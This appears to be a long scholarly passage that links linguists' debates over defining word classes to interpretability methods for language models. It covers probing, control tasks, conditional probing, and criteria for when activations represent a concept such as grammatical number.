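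To get a few large classes, then, a linguist has to use some constructions and ignore others, and the choice can determine the result. *Word class universals and language-particular analysis* (Haspelmath, 2021) gives English examples that point in opposite directions. Nouns and adjectives both need a form of "be" as predicates ("is a student", "is big"), which suggests they belong together. But "the house" is complete, while "the new" usually needs "one" after it, which suggests they don't. Somebody who expects nouns and adjectives to be separate classes can cite "one" and treat "be" as unimportant.

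Croft argues that no prior principle determines which constructions should define the classes, and that in practice linguists pick the tests that yield the classes they already want. He calls this "methodological opportunism" and accused Evans and Osada of it. If the charge is right, the tests don't protect against projection at all. A linguist could reject the categories of Latin grammar, choose the constructions that bring them back, and report that the evidence came from the language itself.

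Croft's own solution is to let each construction define a category, made up of the words that fit it, instead of looking for general word classes within a language. These categories may have sharp boundaries, but they overlap and don't add up to a short list of parts of speech.

The linguist Bas Aarts proposed a less drastic answer in 2004. In his view, word classes have sharp boundaries, but some members have more of the typical properties than others. "Awake" is fully an adjective, but a less typical one than "black". When the tests disagree about where a word belongs, Aarts recommends "weighing up the evidence", in the words of Times Higher Education's review of his later book *Syntactic Gradience* (2008). For example, "near" has an object like a preposition in "near the house", but it also has a comparative like an adjective, as in "nearer the house". To classify it, one would list its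 prepositional and adjectival properties and see which list is longer.

Croft replied that this doesn't solve the original problem, because someone still has to choose which constructions go on the list. The properties are also hard to count. "Nearer the house" and "very near the house" could be two adjective-like properties or two signs of one property, that nearness comes in degrees. Croft also thinks patterns across languages better explain the traditional intuitions about parts of speech. For example, words for objects tend to need the least extra marking when they refer to something, and words for actions tend to need the least when they are predicates. That could be true of languages in general even if the words of any one language don't divide into classes.

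Aarts replied in *In defence of distributional analysis, pace Croft* (2007) that distributional analysis is less flawed than Croft suggests. They disagree less about which words can appear in which positions than about whether a word class is anything more than those facts. Weighing the evidence is sensible when most of the tests agree and only a few words are hard to classify. But it doesn't fully answer Croft, because it leaves open what makes the list of tests fair.

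Evans and Osada have a better reply: the properties of words tend to occur together. If a word can head an ordinary noun phrase, a linguist can predict a good deal about its endings and the other positions it can fill. Because such predictions could fail, they give linguists a reason, independent of the classes they hope to find, to prefer one test to another.

They also argue that much of the apparent fragmentation comes from ignoring meaning. The noun "seed" behaves just like "petal", but "seed" is also a verb, meaning to remove seeds from fruit, and only the verb takes "-ing". If the noun and verb are treated as one word, "seed" and "petal" seem to belong to different classes, because "petal" can't take "-ing".

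Other differences can be real but matter only at some levels of classification. In Kayardild, an Australian language, the word for "give" is the only verb that allows five patterns of case marking, but it takes the same verb endings as thousands of other verbs. Evans and Osada therefore describe classes as a hierarchy, in which a subclass has all the general properties of the larger class and some of its own. This is an answer to the claim that strict testing must produce one class per word, though the linguist still has to show that the general properties occur together in the same words.

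Esa Itkonen applied the objection to Croft himself in *Concerning (Radical) Construction Grammar* (2006), arguing that Croft defines categories by constructions but never explains how to identify the constructions. Itkonen thinks linguists can start with rough versions of both and use each to correct the other, much as children do when learning a language. That seems to describe accurately how linguists work. But if the rough versions come from the linguist's own language, repeated correction may not remove their influence, so this method can't replace a test that the original categories might fail.

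### Fixing the tests in advance

Croft is right that someone has to choose the tests. But a researcher who names them before seeing the results has much less room for opportunism. The categories the researcher expects may still influence which tests are chosen, but the researcher can no longer select results to fit those categories.

Several tests should also agree, and they should be different enough that they could have disagreed. For plural, "is" versus "are" and "was" versus "were" are almost the same test, because both concern the verb. Testing "this" versus "these" or the choice of a later pronoun adds more. If a feature chosen for its effect on verbs also has the right effect on demonstratives and pronouns, that is a successful prediction of the kind Evans and Osada describe. If it affects only verbs, "plural verb feature" is a better name for it.

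Researchers can treat fragmentation in a model the same way. Pythia-70m had separate plural features for people, objects and works such as poems. By Croft's reasoning, these are three categories, and calling them all "plural" may only reflect what an English speaker hoped to find. By Evans and Osada's, they could be subclasses of one category if they share its defining properties. Researchers can check whether all three have the same effect on verbs and on "this" or "these". If they do, there is a good case for a general category with three parts, but a shared label alone is not enough.

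Evans and Osada compared their field to microbiology before Koch's postulates, the agreed conditions for showing that a microbe causes a disease. Without such an agreement, they wrote, evidence that convinces one linguist will seem irrelevant to another. Researchers can fix the tests for concepts in advance without sharing a theory of what concepts are, and doing so lets critics object to the tests before they know whose position the results will favor.

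### How a model differs from a community of speakers

A grammar describes something that many people share. Itkonen distinguishes a convention, which is social, from one speaker's knowledge of it, which is psychological. Croft (2023) treats a word class as a historical population, made up of the many occasions on which people have used certain words and linked by speakers copying earlier uses. A trained model is a single system. It learned from a community's writing, but its weights aren't a convention that anyone follows.

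A linguist can treat disagreement between speakers as variation within a community and still describe what most speakers do. For example, some younger speakers of Mundari reject the word *tan*, "be", with plural subjects, although speakers of all ages accept it with singular ones. Hoffmann recorded a sentence in which "fowl" is a verb meaning "acquire fowls", and Maki Purti rejected it but accepted a version with one fewer ending. If a feature in one model fails on a tenth of all nouns, there are no other speakers to compare it with, so the failure is a fact about that model. But a result from one model is weak evidence about language models in general, just as one speaker's habits are weak evidence about Mundari. Researchers can train the same design again from different random starting points and see which results recur.

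Linguists can ask a speaker whether a sentence is acceptable and what it means. A model can answer the same questions, but its answers may not reflect how it processes the sentence. The probability it assigns to a sentence is more useful, since a researcher can compute it for any sentence, but this depends on plausibility as well as grammar. For example, "God turned me into a table" is grammatical but improbable. Comparing sentences that differ in one word, such as "the key is" and "the key are", removes much of this problem.

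Speakers' judgements have a similar weakness. Linguists often cite "the awake children" as unacceptable, yet Mansfield found "fully awake children" in a medical article about removing breathing tubes, where the phrase naturally distinguished them from children still under anaesthetic. Without context, speakers can reject a grammatical phrase simply because the situation it describes is unusual. Researchers can guard against the same mistake when testing a model by trying each phrase in many contexts.

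Researchers studying a model can run the kind of full check that Evans and Osada had to forgo. Testing 3,824 words in ten positions takes 38,240 sentences. Working through them with a speaker would take months, but a small model can process them in an afternoon. Interpretability researchers therefore have much less excuse for testing only a few dozen nouns.

The largest difference is that researchers can edit a model's internal states. Linguists can change a sentence and ask a speaker about the result, but they can't remove whatever represents "noun" and see which sentences the speaker then gets wrong. Doing this with a model lets researchers test whether a feature helps produce a pattern, as well as whether it matches one. If a feature passes every distributional test but removing it changes nothing, researchers have found a category in the activations but not the part of the model that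 uses it.

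## Information, use and the possibility of error

Many things carry information about other things without representing them. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. The map represents the streets but not the ink, because people use it to navigate the streets and nobody uses it to do anything that depends on the ink.

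Machine learning researchers often call any activation between a model's input and its output a "representation". In that sense, every model trivially represents everything it processes. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more narrowly, for an internal state that stands in for a feature of the world or the input so that the system can act on that feature.

On most accounts, a representation can also be wrong, which a mere correlation can't be. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) cites the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict definition of information. A state carries the information that something is so only if, given the state and suitable background conditions, it is certain to be so, which means the information can't be false. But when a model writes "the key to the cabinets are", a natural explanation is that it took the subject to be plural. That explanation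 makes sense only if the model has a state that can stand for "plural" when the subject is singular.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these ideas into criteria for language models. Harding divides a model at some layer. The part before it produces an activation for each input, and the part after it turns that activation into an output. The activations represent a property, such as the number of the subject, if they meet three criteria:

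- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform a particular task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activation for a given input can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

A probe that succeeds on examples it wasn't trained on is enough to show that an activation contains information about a concept. To show that the model uses this information, a researcher reduces it, leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, and checks that the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model gives "is" 99% and "are" 1% after "the man with the children". If removing information about grammatical number changes this to 50% each, the model was using that information. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its output may be worse, but it still prefers a singular verb as strongly as before, so this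 is not the expected effect.

Harding's test for misrepresentation corrects the information instead of removing it. Suppose BERT, an early language model from Google, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher changes the activation so that it marks "waltzes" as a noun, again leaving everything else alone. If the suspicion is right, BERT should now give the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical.

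This kind of error differs from having no representation at all. BERT can misrepresent the part of speech of "waltzes" only if its activations carry information about parts of speech in general.

Harding calls the criteria building blocks for a theory of representation and doesn't claim they are necessary and sufficient. Real experiments can only approximate the tests, since nobody can check that an edit has left every other property unchanged.

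### What a model's mistakes can reveal

Agreement errors provide a way to look for misrepresentation before editing anything. Here is an example with invented numbers. A model reads 1,000 phrases like "the key to the cabinets", each with a singular subject and a plural attractor. It continues with "is" 900 times and with "are" 100 times. Researchers have trained two probes on other sentences to predict the subject's number, using activations from different parts of the model. These are the results on the 1,000 phrases:

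| Model writes | Probe A: singular | Probe A: plural | Probe B: singular | Probe B: plural |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "is" (900 phrases) | 885 | 15 | 810 | 90 |
| "are" (100 phrases) | 15 | 85 | 90 | 10 |

Both probes are right about the subject on 900 of the 1,000 phrases. But probe A predicts "plural" on 85% of the phrases where the model makes a mistake and on fewer than 2% of the others. Probe B predicts "plural" 10% of the time in both cases, so its mistakes are unrelated to the model's.

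Probe A is better evidence of representation. When the model chooses the right verb, the verb and the subject have the same number, so a probe can get that number right even if the activations it reads have nothing to do with the verb. The model's errors are more informative because the two numbers then differ. Nobody trained probe A to predict the model's verb, yet it is wrong about the subject on nearly the same phrases where the model gets the verb wrong. A good explanation is that the activations it reads have the wrong value on those phrases, and that the model's choice of verb depends on those activations.

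A perfect probe would be weaker evidence. If it predicted "singular" on all 1,000 phrases, it would show that the activations contained the correct information even when the model wrote "are". Either the model doesn't use those activations to choose the verb, or the error arose later.

A match like probe A's could still have another cause. Just before the verb, the model may already be close to outputting "are", and the probe may be detecting that verb rather than the subject's number. Taking the activations from an earlier word reduces this problem. An unusual noun may also disrupt two copies of the information at once, with the probe reading the copy the model doesn't use. Correcting the activations would test this.

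*Under the Hood* ran both parts of this test on an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory. Averaged over all the words in a sentence, probes for number in the network's second layer were right 90% of the time when the network ranked the correct verb higher, but only 62% of the time when it ranked the wrong one higher. After an attractor, accuracy dipped slightly in the first group and fell below chance in the second. Accuracy reliably below chance means that the probe usually gives the *opposite* number, as one would expect if the network had misrepresented the subject. The paper instead describes the network as having no information about number left at that point, but that should produce about 50% accuracy, since there are two possible answers.

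Accuracy was already lower at the subject, before any attractor appeared, so a plural noun like "cabinets" probably isn't the whole cause of such errors. The network may have encoded "key" poorly from the start.

The researchers then changed the activations slightly just after the subject, so that the probe's prediction moved towards the correct grammatical number, and ran the network on the rest of the sentence. The share of correct verbs rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, but the test had only 41 original sentences, so the gain was about three sentences. On 369 nonsense versions, made by swapping in random words of the same kinds, the share rose from 70.7% to 75.6%, or about 18 sentences.

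They didn't compare this with an equally large edit unrelated to number. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows why that comparison matters. The study gave models a hint that changed their answers, then tested whether they used the hint again when explaining those answers. In the strongest case, editing the activations along a direction for the hint had a clear effect, but a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of that effect. An arbitrary edit to the LSTM would probably break about as many verbs as it fixed, so the improvement is still some evidence of misrepresentation, though not much.

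Some errors are not good evidence of misrepresentation. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) trained a network to restore missing endings on Basque words, then trained probes to predict grammatical properties such as case and number from the network's state. The state largely contained the information the network needed even when it produced the wrong ending, so the network seems to have failed to use information it had. But the probes were small neural networks themselves, and they may have extracted information that the rest of the network couldn't.

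### Must a representation be tied to a task, or able to be wrong?

Yetman agrees with Harding that a representation has to carry information the system uses, but sets out different conditions. An internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state has a causal role in producing that behaviour. "Robust" means the behaviour survives small changes in circumstances. Yetman claims only that these conditions are jointly sufficient.

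One of Yetman's objections is that Harding ties representation to a single task. A map of Toronto explains how somebody can get from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and from any point in the city to any other. If we said only that it represents the streets for that first trip, we would lose most of the explanation. Similarly, a plural representation should help explain more than a model's choice of verb.

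The objection is right about what a general claim should explain, but Yetman's account partly shares the problem. Behaviour is robust only over some range of circumstances, and Yetman accepts that the relevant range depends on what one wants to explain. In practice, the two accounts therefore lead to similar experiments. Researchers can apply Harding's criteria separately to verbs, demonstratives and pronouns, and make the general claim only if the same activations meet them in every case.

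Yetman also denies that misrepresentation should be a criterion. Suppose a map shows Toronto's highways correctly and gets everything else wrong. A driver who stays on the highways will do as well with it as with a perfect map. A driver who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost. So the accuracy of a representation alone doesn't determine whether someone using it succeeds.

But neither example is a representation that can't be wrong. The highway map is wrong about the side streets, and Harding's criterion requires only that such errors be possible. Yetman also mentions knowledge, which represents the world but by definition can't be false. But a state that counts as knowledge might have been a false belief if the world had been different.

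The maps do show a weakness in Harding's *test* for misrepresentation. A model might misrepresent "key" as plural and still write "is", because another part of it computed the number separately. Correcting the activation wouldn't improve the verb, so the test would miss the error. Harding acknowledges that misrepresentation doesn't always harm performance. It therefore makes sense to treat a match between the probe's errors and the model's as extra evidence for a representation, but not to reject a representation just because no one has found an error in it, since a model that always chose the right verb would have no errors to examine.

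### Standards for beliefs

Unlike a belief, such as the belief that there are several keys on the table, a concept such as plural isn't true or false. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for deciding whether an internal state works like a belief. The table compares each standard with what we might require of a concept.

| Standard | For beliefs | For the concept of plural |
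|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The beliefs are mostly true on questions the model should be able to answer | The activations mostly give the right number |
| Coherence | The beliefs are logically consistent and don't change when somebody rephrases a sentence | No direct equivalent |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading beliefs works for cities, numbers and other subjects | The same way of reading number works for people, objects and poems |
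| Use | The beliefs help to determine the output | Number helps to determine the verb |

Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy criterion corresponds to Harding's information criterion, and both lists include use. Herrmann and Levinstein leave out misrepresentation because it would be redundant, since anything that can mark a sentence as true can also mark a false sentence as true.

Coherence is specific to beliefs. If a model believes that Paris is in France, it should disbelieve that Paris is not in France. In earlier work, the same two philosophers found that probes for truth failed this requirement. When they added sentences with "not" to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned something that went along with truth only in the original sentences. A noun like "keys" can't be negated in this way, so it has no comparable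 test. The closest equivalent is probably the way grammatical number combines, since "the key and the lock" is plural although both nouns are singular.

Herrmann and Levinstein say that uniformity has no equivalent for linguistic properties either. That seems wrong when the claim is about a general concept. Pythia-70m, for example, has separate plural features for people, objects and works such as poems, so the question of uniformity applies there too. Herrmann and Levinstein value uniformity partly because it would let researchers read a model's beliefs on subjects where the researchers don't know the answer. They accept that a model might keep track of truth in a more piecemeal way.

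Use is much easier to test for grammar than for beliefs. Editing a model's representation of grammatical number should change the verb it produces, but how a true belief should change its behavior depends on what the model is trying to do. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs would help a model deceive people as well as inform them.

### From representing a property to having a concept

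A model could meet all three of Harding's criteria with a state that only helps it choose verb forms. The model would represent whether the subject is singular or plural, but many philosophers would hesitate to say that it had the concept of plural, because they expect a concept to combine with other concepts.

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a generality constraint in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982): somebody who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. If I can think that the key is lost and that the dog is old, I can also think that the key is old and that the dog is lost. If I couldn't, it would be doubtful that my first thought was made up of separate ideas of the key and of being lost. It might have been a single response to a familiar situation.

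Philosophers disagree about how far this ability has to extend. *Invertebrate Minds* describes a strong version of the requirement, on which a creature must be able to think every possible combination of its concepts. This seems too demanding. It isn't clear what it would be to think that a dog is divisible by three, and someone who can't make sense of the idea may still have the concepts of dogs and of division. *The generality of particular thought* argues against Evans's strong version and defends a weaker one.

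Whether an animal counts as having concepts can depend on which version of the generality constraint is used. Carruthers (2012), in *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, argues that some versions are poorly motivated and that the others support the view that invertebrates have concepts. Aguilera Dreyse (2011), in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, responds to earlier work by Carruthers and concludes that honeybees do not satisfy the constraint. *Varieties of the generality constraint* warns that arguments run into trouble when people appeal to the constraint without saying which interpretation they mean.

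For a language model, the constraint has to apply to the states that produce the sentences, not just to the sentences. A very short program could print "the key is old" and "the dog is lost" by picking words from two lists. A model that builds combinations from reusable parts needs 1,020 of them to represent every pairing of 1,000 nouns with 20 properties, while a model that stored each combination separately would need 20,000 entries. To satisfy the constraint, the model's representation of plural would have to be a reusable part of this kind.

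It would also have to work with different kinds of thought. *Concepts and the Modularity of Thought* (2010) argues that a mind made up entirely of specialized modules can't satisfy the generality constraint, because concepts must combine freely whatever they are about. A model would have a similar problem if one mechanism handled number for verbs, another handled it for pronouns, and neither contributed when somebody asked how many keys there were. Each mechanism might pass Harding's criteria for its own task, so the constraint is another reason to take Yetman's objection about single tasks seriously.

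The weaker version is the practical one to test, provided researchers choose which combinations to test beforehand. For plural, these should include questions about quantity as well as agreement. After a text about a single pair of scissors, a model should continue "the scissors" with "are" but still answer "one" when asked how many pairs there are. If the same state controlled both answers, the model would not be separating a rule about English words from the idea of there being more than one thing.

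## What a probe shows

Researchers usually offer a probe as the first evidence that a model represents a concept. To train one for grammatical number, they set aside some of the labelled nouns for testing and adjust the probe's weights on the rest until its probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The usual measure of misfit is the average of −log p(correct label), which is zero if the probe always gives the correct label a probability of 1. Researchers then compare the probe's accuracy on the test nouns with the accuracy of always giving the more common label.

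Some probes are simpler to fit. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, average the activations for each label and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the probe's direction, with nothing else to adjust.

Comparing a probe's accuracy only with that of always guessing the more common label can make the probe look better than it is. Wang and colleagues trained a probe on Pythia-410M to predict, from the activation just before a verb, whether the verb would be singular or plural. The probe was right 93% of the time, compared with 66.9% for always guessing the more common label and 84.7% for a classifier that saw only the last word before the verb. Each sentence had between one and four attractors, which are nouns between the subject and the verb that differ from the subject in number. The last word was therefore often a noun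 like "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet", and the classifier had probably learned to answer with the opposite of that noun's number. Without seeing the subject, it achieved about two thirds of the probe's improvement over always guessing the more common label.

### Memorized words

Activations usually make it easy to tell which word the model has just read. A probe for grammatical number can therefore score well by memorizing that "keys" is plural and "dog" is singular, without finding anything that the activations for "keys" and "women" have in common. Testing it on new sentences won't expose this, because most of their words also occur in the training sentences.

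Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure the problem. They studied probes for parts of speech, using 45 labels such as "plural noun", on ELMo, a language model from 2018. For each distinct word they drew one of the 45 labels at random and gave it to every occurrence of that word. "Dog" might become a preposition and "the" a plural noun, everywhere in the data. A new probe then had to learn these labels from the same activations. They call this a control task. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the only way to get them right is to recognize each word and recall its label. The measure they proposed is

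selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

Here are their results for two probes, restated as correct answers per 1,000 words. One is linear, and the other is a small neural network with a hidden layer of 1,000 units.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear | 972 | 712 | 260 (26.0 points) |
| Neural network | 973 | 928 | 45 (4.5 points) |

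The two probes have similar accuracy, but the neural network learned arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones. This shows that it could have memorized the real labels, not that it did, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence that ELMo's activations represent parts of speech. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only a tenth of a point, so most of the network's capacity had been useful only for memorizing.

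Selectivity is still a standard control, but its values are hard to compare between concepts. If half the nouns are plural, guessing gets half the random labels right, so a probe for grammatical number can't have a selectivity much above 50 points, while a probe with 45 labels can.

Selectivity also suits some concepts better than others. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama-3.1-8B. In English, linear probes for inflection, which includes singular and plural, were right 90% to 100% of the time at nearly every layer, with a selectivity of 40 to 60 points. Other probes had to identify the dictionary word behind each form, such as "walk" for "walked". In early layers these were right 80% to 100% of the time, but their selectivity was close to zero. Li and Subramani attribute most of this accuracy to surface correlations, but the task itself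 could also explain the low selectivity. To find the dictionary word for "walked", a probe mostly needs to recognize "walked", and the control task requires only the same recognition. The two scores would therefore be close even if the model represented word identity perfectly. Selectivity is informative about categories that many words share, such as plural.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too easy and too unlike language. A lookup table with no learned weights can do them: if a word occurred in training, return its label, and otherwise return the most common label. Its accuracy is

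1 − (share of test words that are new) × (share of test labels that are not the most common one)

If 5% of the test words are new and the most common label covers 15% of cases, a lookup table that guesses the most common label for new words would score 1 − 0.05 × 0.85, or 95.75%, on the control task. This is a weak objection, because control tasks are meant to measure how well a probe can act as a lookup table. The paper's stronger objection is that a word always has the same label in a control task, so the probe never needs context. It does need context to label "sheep" correctly, since the word is singular in some sentences and plural in others.

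Control tasks also rest on the assumption that success with random labels is due to the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this, after finding that control tasks ranked its probe as the least selective while its other tests suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang's results also give some reason for doubt. The same kind of linear probe got 71.2% of the random labels right from ELMo's first layer, 65.2% from its second, and 75.7% from a version whose upper layers had never been trained. So the score also depends on how easily the probe can recognize words from the activations.

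Comparing layers is difficult when the more accurate probe is less selective. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang left open which layer represents parts of speech better.

### What the activations add

Two years later, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, replaced the question with a more exact one: how much do the activations help somebody who already knows the word? Let Y be the label, R the activation and B a baseline, such as the fixed list of numbers a model assigns to a word before it takes any context into account. They measure

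H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, R)

Each H is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, that remains when using the best probe in a chosen class, such as all linear probes. It equals the lowest average of −log₂ p(correct label) that any probe in the class can achieve. In practice, researchers train one probe on B followed by zeros and another on B followed by R, then subtract the second probe's average from the first's.

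Restricting the class of probes is essential because a probe without limits could do all the model's work itself, starting from the raw text. It could even decrypt an encrypted document. If such probes were allowed, an activation would never count as containing more information than the sentence that produced it, and a model could never count as making information easier to find. With linear probes, H measures the information that is present in the activation in a simple form.

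The alternative of testing R and B separately and comparing the scores can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are 100 nouns, half of them plural. For 90, the word alone shows whether it is singular or plural. The other 10, also half plural, are words like "sheep", where only the context shows which. Suppose also that a layer of the model has lost all the information about number that came from the words themselves and kept only what the context provides about the 10 ambiguous nouns.

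| The probe sees | Uncertainty left, in bits per noun |
|---|---:|
| The word (B) | 0.1 |
| The activation (R) | 0.9 |
| Both | 0 |

Conditional probing shows that the activation adds 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 bits of information about number, which is all the uncertainty that the word leaves. If a researcher compared the two directly instead, the activation would look 0.8 bits *worse* than the word, and they might conclude that the layer no longer encodes number.

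In ELMo, direct comparison showed that the first layer gave 0.20 bits more information about broad parts of speech than the baseline, and the second layer 0.16 bits more. With conditional probing, the first layer added 0.22 bits and the second 0.20. The first layer is still ahead, but half of its original lead was information that the word alone supplies. In RoBERTa, a later model, direct comparison suggested that the deeper layers lose information about parts of speech. Conditional probing showed that they lose only the information available from the word alone and keep the information that depends on context.

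How much a probe's result shows depends on the baseline it is compared with. Someone had to work out that the right baseline for the verb probe on Pythia-410M is the last word before the verb.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes another remedy, which Voita and Titov proposed in 2020. They measure the effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy, such as the number of training examples. A pattern that many words share should take fewer examples to learn than a long list of exceptions. Hewitt and colleagues consider this compatible with their method, since one can condition on a baseline and also measure effort.

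### Which distinction the probe has found

Neither control tasks nor conditional probing can rule out that a probe is reading something that only correlates with the concept. A probe that relied on the ending "-s", for example, could label thousands of nouns correctly but would do poorly on a control task, where one word's random label doesn't help predict another's. It would therefore have high selectivity.

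Hewitt and Liang compared the errors of a linear probe and a neural network probe on ELMo, using labels that distinguish singular from plural proper nouns. The neural network often mislabeled "Dataproducts", a company name, and "Systems", part of a company name, as plural. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the neural network detected signs of plurality and signs of being a name separately, then created its own category by combining them. If so, the neural network, though more powerful, gave a less accurate picture of what ELMo represents.

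A probe that separates "keys" from "key" detects some distinction, but it could be between words that go with "are" and words that go with "is", between several things and one, or between words with and without "-s". Telling these apart requires testing the probe on words like "children", "bus" and "scissors". A linguist who has found one distributional difference, like the one among Santali words, faces much the same problem.

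A difference can exist without anything depending on it. For example, English nouns with an odd number of letters differ reliably from those with an even number, but no rule of grammar depends on that difference.

The best way to deal with correlates is to test the probe on a different kind of material, where the correlate no longer accompanies the concept. Li and Kim did this for grammaticality, the property that separates "These dogs like to jump" from "These dogs likes to jump". They used 40 sets of English sentences, each built around one kind of error. In each of 25 models, they fitted a probe to one set at a time and tested it on all 40. They counted a test as a success if the probe beat one fitted to shuffled labels by a statistically significant margin of at least five percentage points.

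On average, 55.9% of the tests succeeded. The success rate was 8% for the smallest model, Pythia-14m, and 94% for Llama-3.1-8B. Leaving out tests on the kind of error a probe was fitted to made little difference, so probes often detected quite different kinds of error as well.

Li and Kim then tested whether the probes might have been detecting probability, since ungrammatical sentences are usually improbable. They fitted probes to ungrammatical sentences to which the model assigned high probability and grammatical ones to which it assigned low probability. A probe that relied on probability should then have failed, but no model's average accuracy fell by more than 3.2 points. They also tested the grammar probes on sentences that differed in plausibility, truth or vividness instead of grammar. Only 11% of these tests succeeded, and about as many did in the other direction. Finally, they applied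 the method to the word just before the error, "dogs", where neither sentence is ungrammatical yet, and the probes detected no difference.

Five points above chance is a lenient threshold, and 11% is still above zero. Li and Kim accept that their direction mixes grammaticality with a weaker signal of general acceptability. Still, a probe that passes these tests is much better evidence than one with 97% accuracy on more of the same kind of data, because Li and Kim specified the rival explanations and ran tests that could have supported each one.

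Transfer can also fail for a probe that looked sound. Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, gave models small branching trees with numbered nodes and asked for the shortest path from one node to another. They trained probes on the activations at the nodes in the model's answer. One probe predicted the distance between two nodes, meaning the number of steps along the tree. It looked for a projection P that made

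‖Px₁ − Px₂‖ ≈ number of steps between node 1 and node 2

where x₁ and x₂ are the nodes' activations, first reduced to ten numbers each. The other was a linear probe for a node's depth, which is its distance from the root of the tree.

The training trees had one or two levels below the root, or three or seven nodes. In the largest model, which has 14 billion parameters, both probes did well on test trees of the same size. On trees with three or four levels and up to 31 nodes, the distance probe's predictions still correlated strongly with the true distances, but the depth probe's correlation was only about 0.2 to 0.3, so it accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in depth.

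Dawes and colleagues suggest that a model can work out distance from how two nodes relate to each other, while depth requires a stable point of reference at the root. The probe could also have failed because it detected a correlate of depth. In a full tree with two levels, every node at depth 2 is the end of a branch, and no other node is. A probe that detected ends of branches would predict depth fairly well in such a tree and badly in larger ones, especially since some of those had nodes missing. Under either explanation, the test on small trees could not have shown that "depth" was the wrong name for what the probe detected.

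When Dawes and colleagues fitted new probes to the steps of the same model's solutions to school mathematics problems, the correlation was 0.49 for depth and 0.29 for distance. It would therefore be premature to conclude that the model has distance but not depth.

### Readable before it is used

A probe that passes all these checks meets Harding's criterion of information, but the model may not use the information the probe detects. Two recent studies tracked models through training to test whether a concept becomes readable by a probe at the same time as it becomes useful to the model.

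Wang and colleagues compared their verb probe with Pythia-410M's preference for grammatical over ungrammatical verbs. The probe's selectivity rose fastest around training step 300, while the model's choice of verbs improved fastest around step 1,400. So for some time, the activations contained better information about grammatical number than the model's choices reflected.

Word frequency shows the opposite order. Early in training, models predict common words regardless of context. Pythia-410M's predictions came closest to word frequencies at step 256, then moved away as it learned to use context. But a probe could still read a word's frequency from the activations just as well at the end of training, so its score did not reflect the change in the model's behaviour.

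The main purpose of the study was to separate the learning of a concept from the general reduction of the model's prediction error, or loss. At any point in training, one can calculate how sensitive the loss is to a small change in the activations in each direction. Wang and colleagues measured the share π of this sensitivity (squared) that falls within the k directions a probe uses. Out of d directions in total, k random ones would capture a share of k/d on average. So they define

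engagement = log₂(π ÷ (k/d))

and subtract the engagement of a control-task probe from that of the real one. They call the difference Concept Energy. Their part-of-speech probe uses 15 of Pythia-410M's 1,024 directions, and random ones would capture about 1.5% of the sensitivity. If the probe's directions captured 3%, its engagement would be 1.

Wang and colleagues tracked 12 concepts, including parts of speech and types of name, at 19 points in the training of two models. For 11 of the 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and 9 in Pythia-1B, Concept Energy reached its first peak before selectivity rose fastest. But that order depends on how Concept Energy is dated. When they used the point at which half of its total had accumulated, it came first for only 4 of the 12 concepts in each model. A more robust difference is that selectivity mostly rose and stayed high, while Concept Energy often fell again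 or had several peaks. So a probe score can stay constant while the extent to which the model's predictions depend on those directions changes greatly. Wang and colleagues warn that even Concept Energy is not evidence that a model uses a concept.

To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, one has to change the activations and look at what the model writes. Li and Subramani report that inflection is highly steerable because adding the difference between the average singular and plural activations usually switched the probe's prediction of number. They acknowledge that they didn't measure the model's output, so the result mainly confirms that the probe responds to that direction in the activations.

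Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, did look at the output. The study covers six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training, on four families of simple tasks with a known right answer. Xun made three measurements:

- **Can a probe read the relevant variable?** The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. It was at least 0.99 for every model at step 1,000, the earliest point tested.
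- **Does the model's own output reflect it?** On the same scale, the largest model started at 0.52 and passed 0.9 only at the end of training, at step 143,000.
- **Does adding the probe's direction to the activations improve the answer?** In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, it had no more effect than adding random directions of the same size. In four early cases it made the answers worse, and in one it made them better.

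The only improvement was in the largest model at step 8,000, and it had disappeared by step 16,000. With 48 comparisons at this threshold, one would expect about two to pass it by chance.

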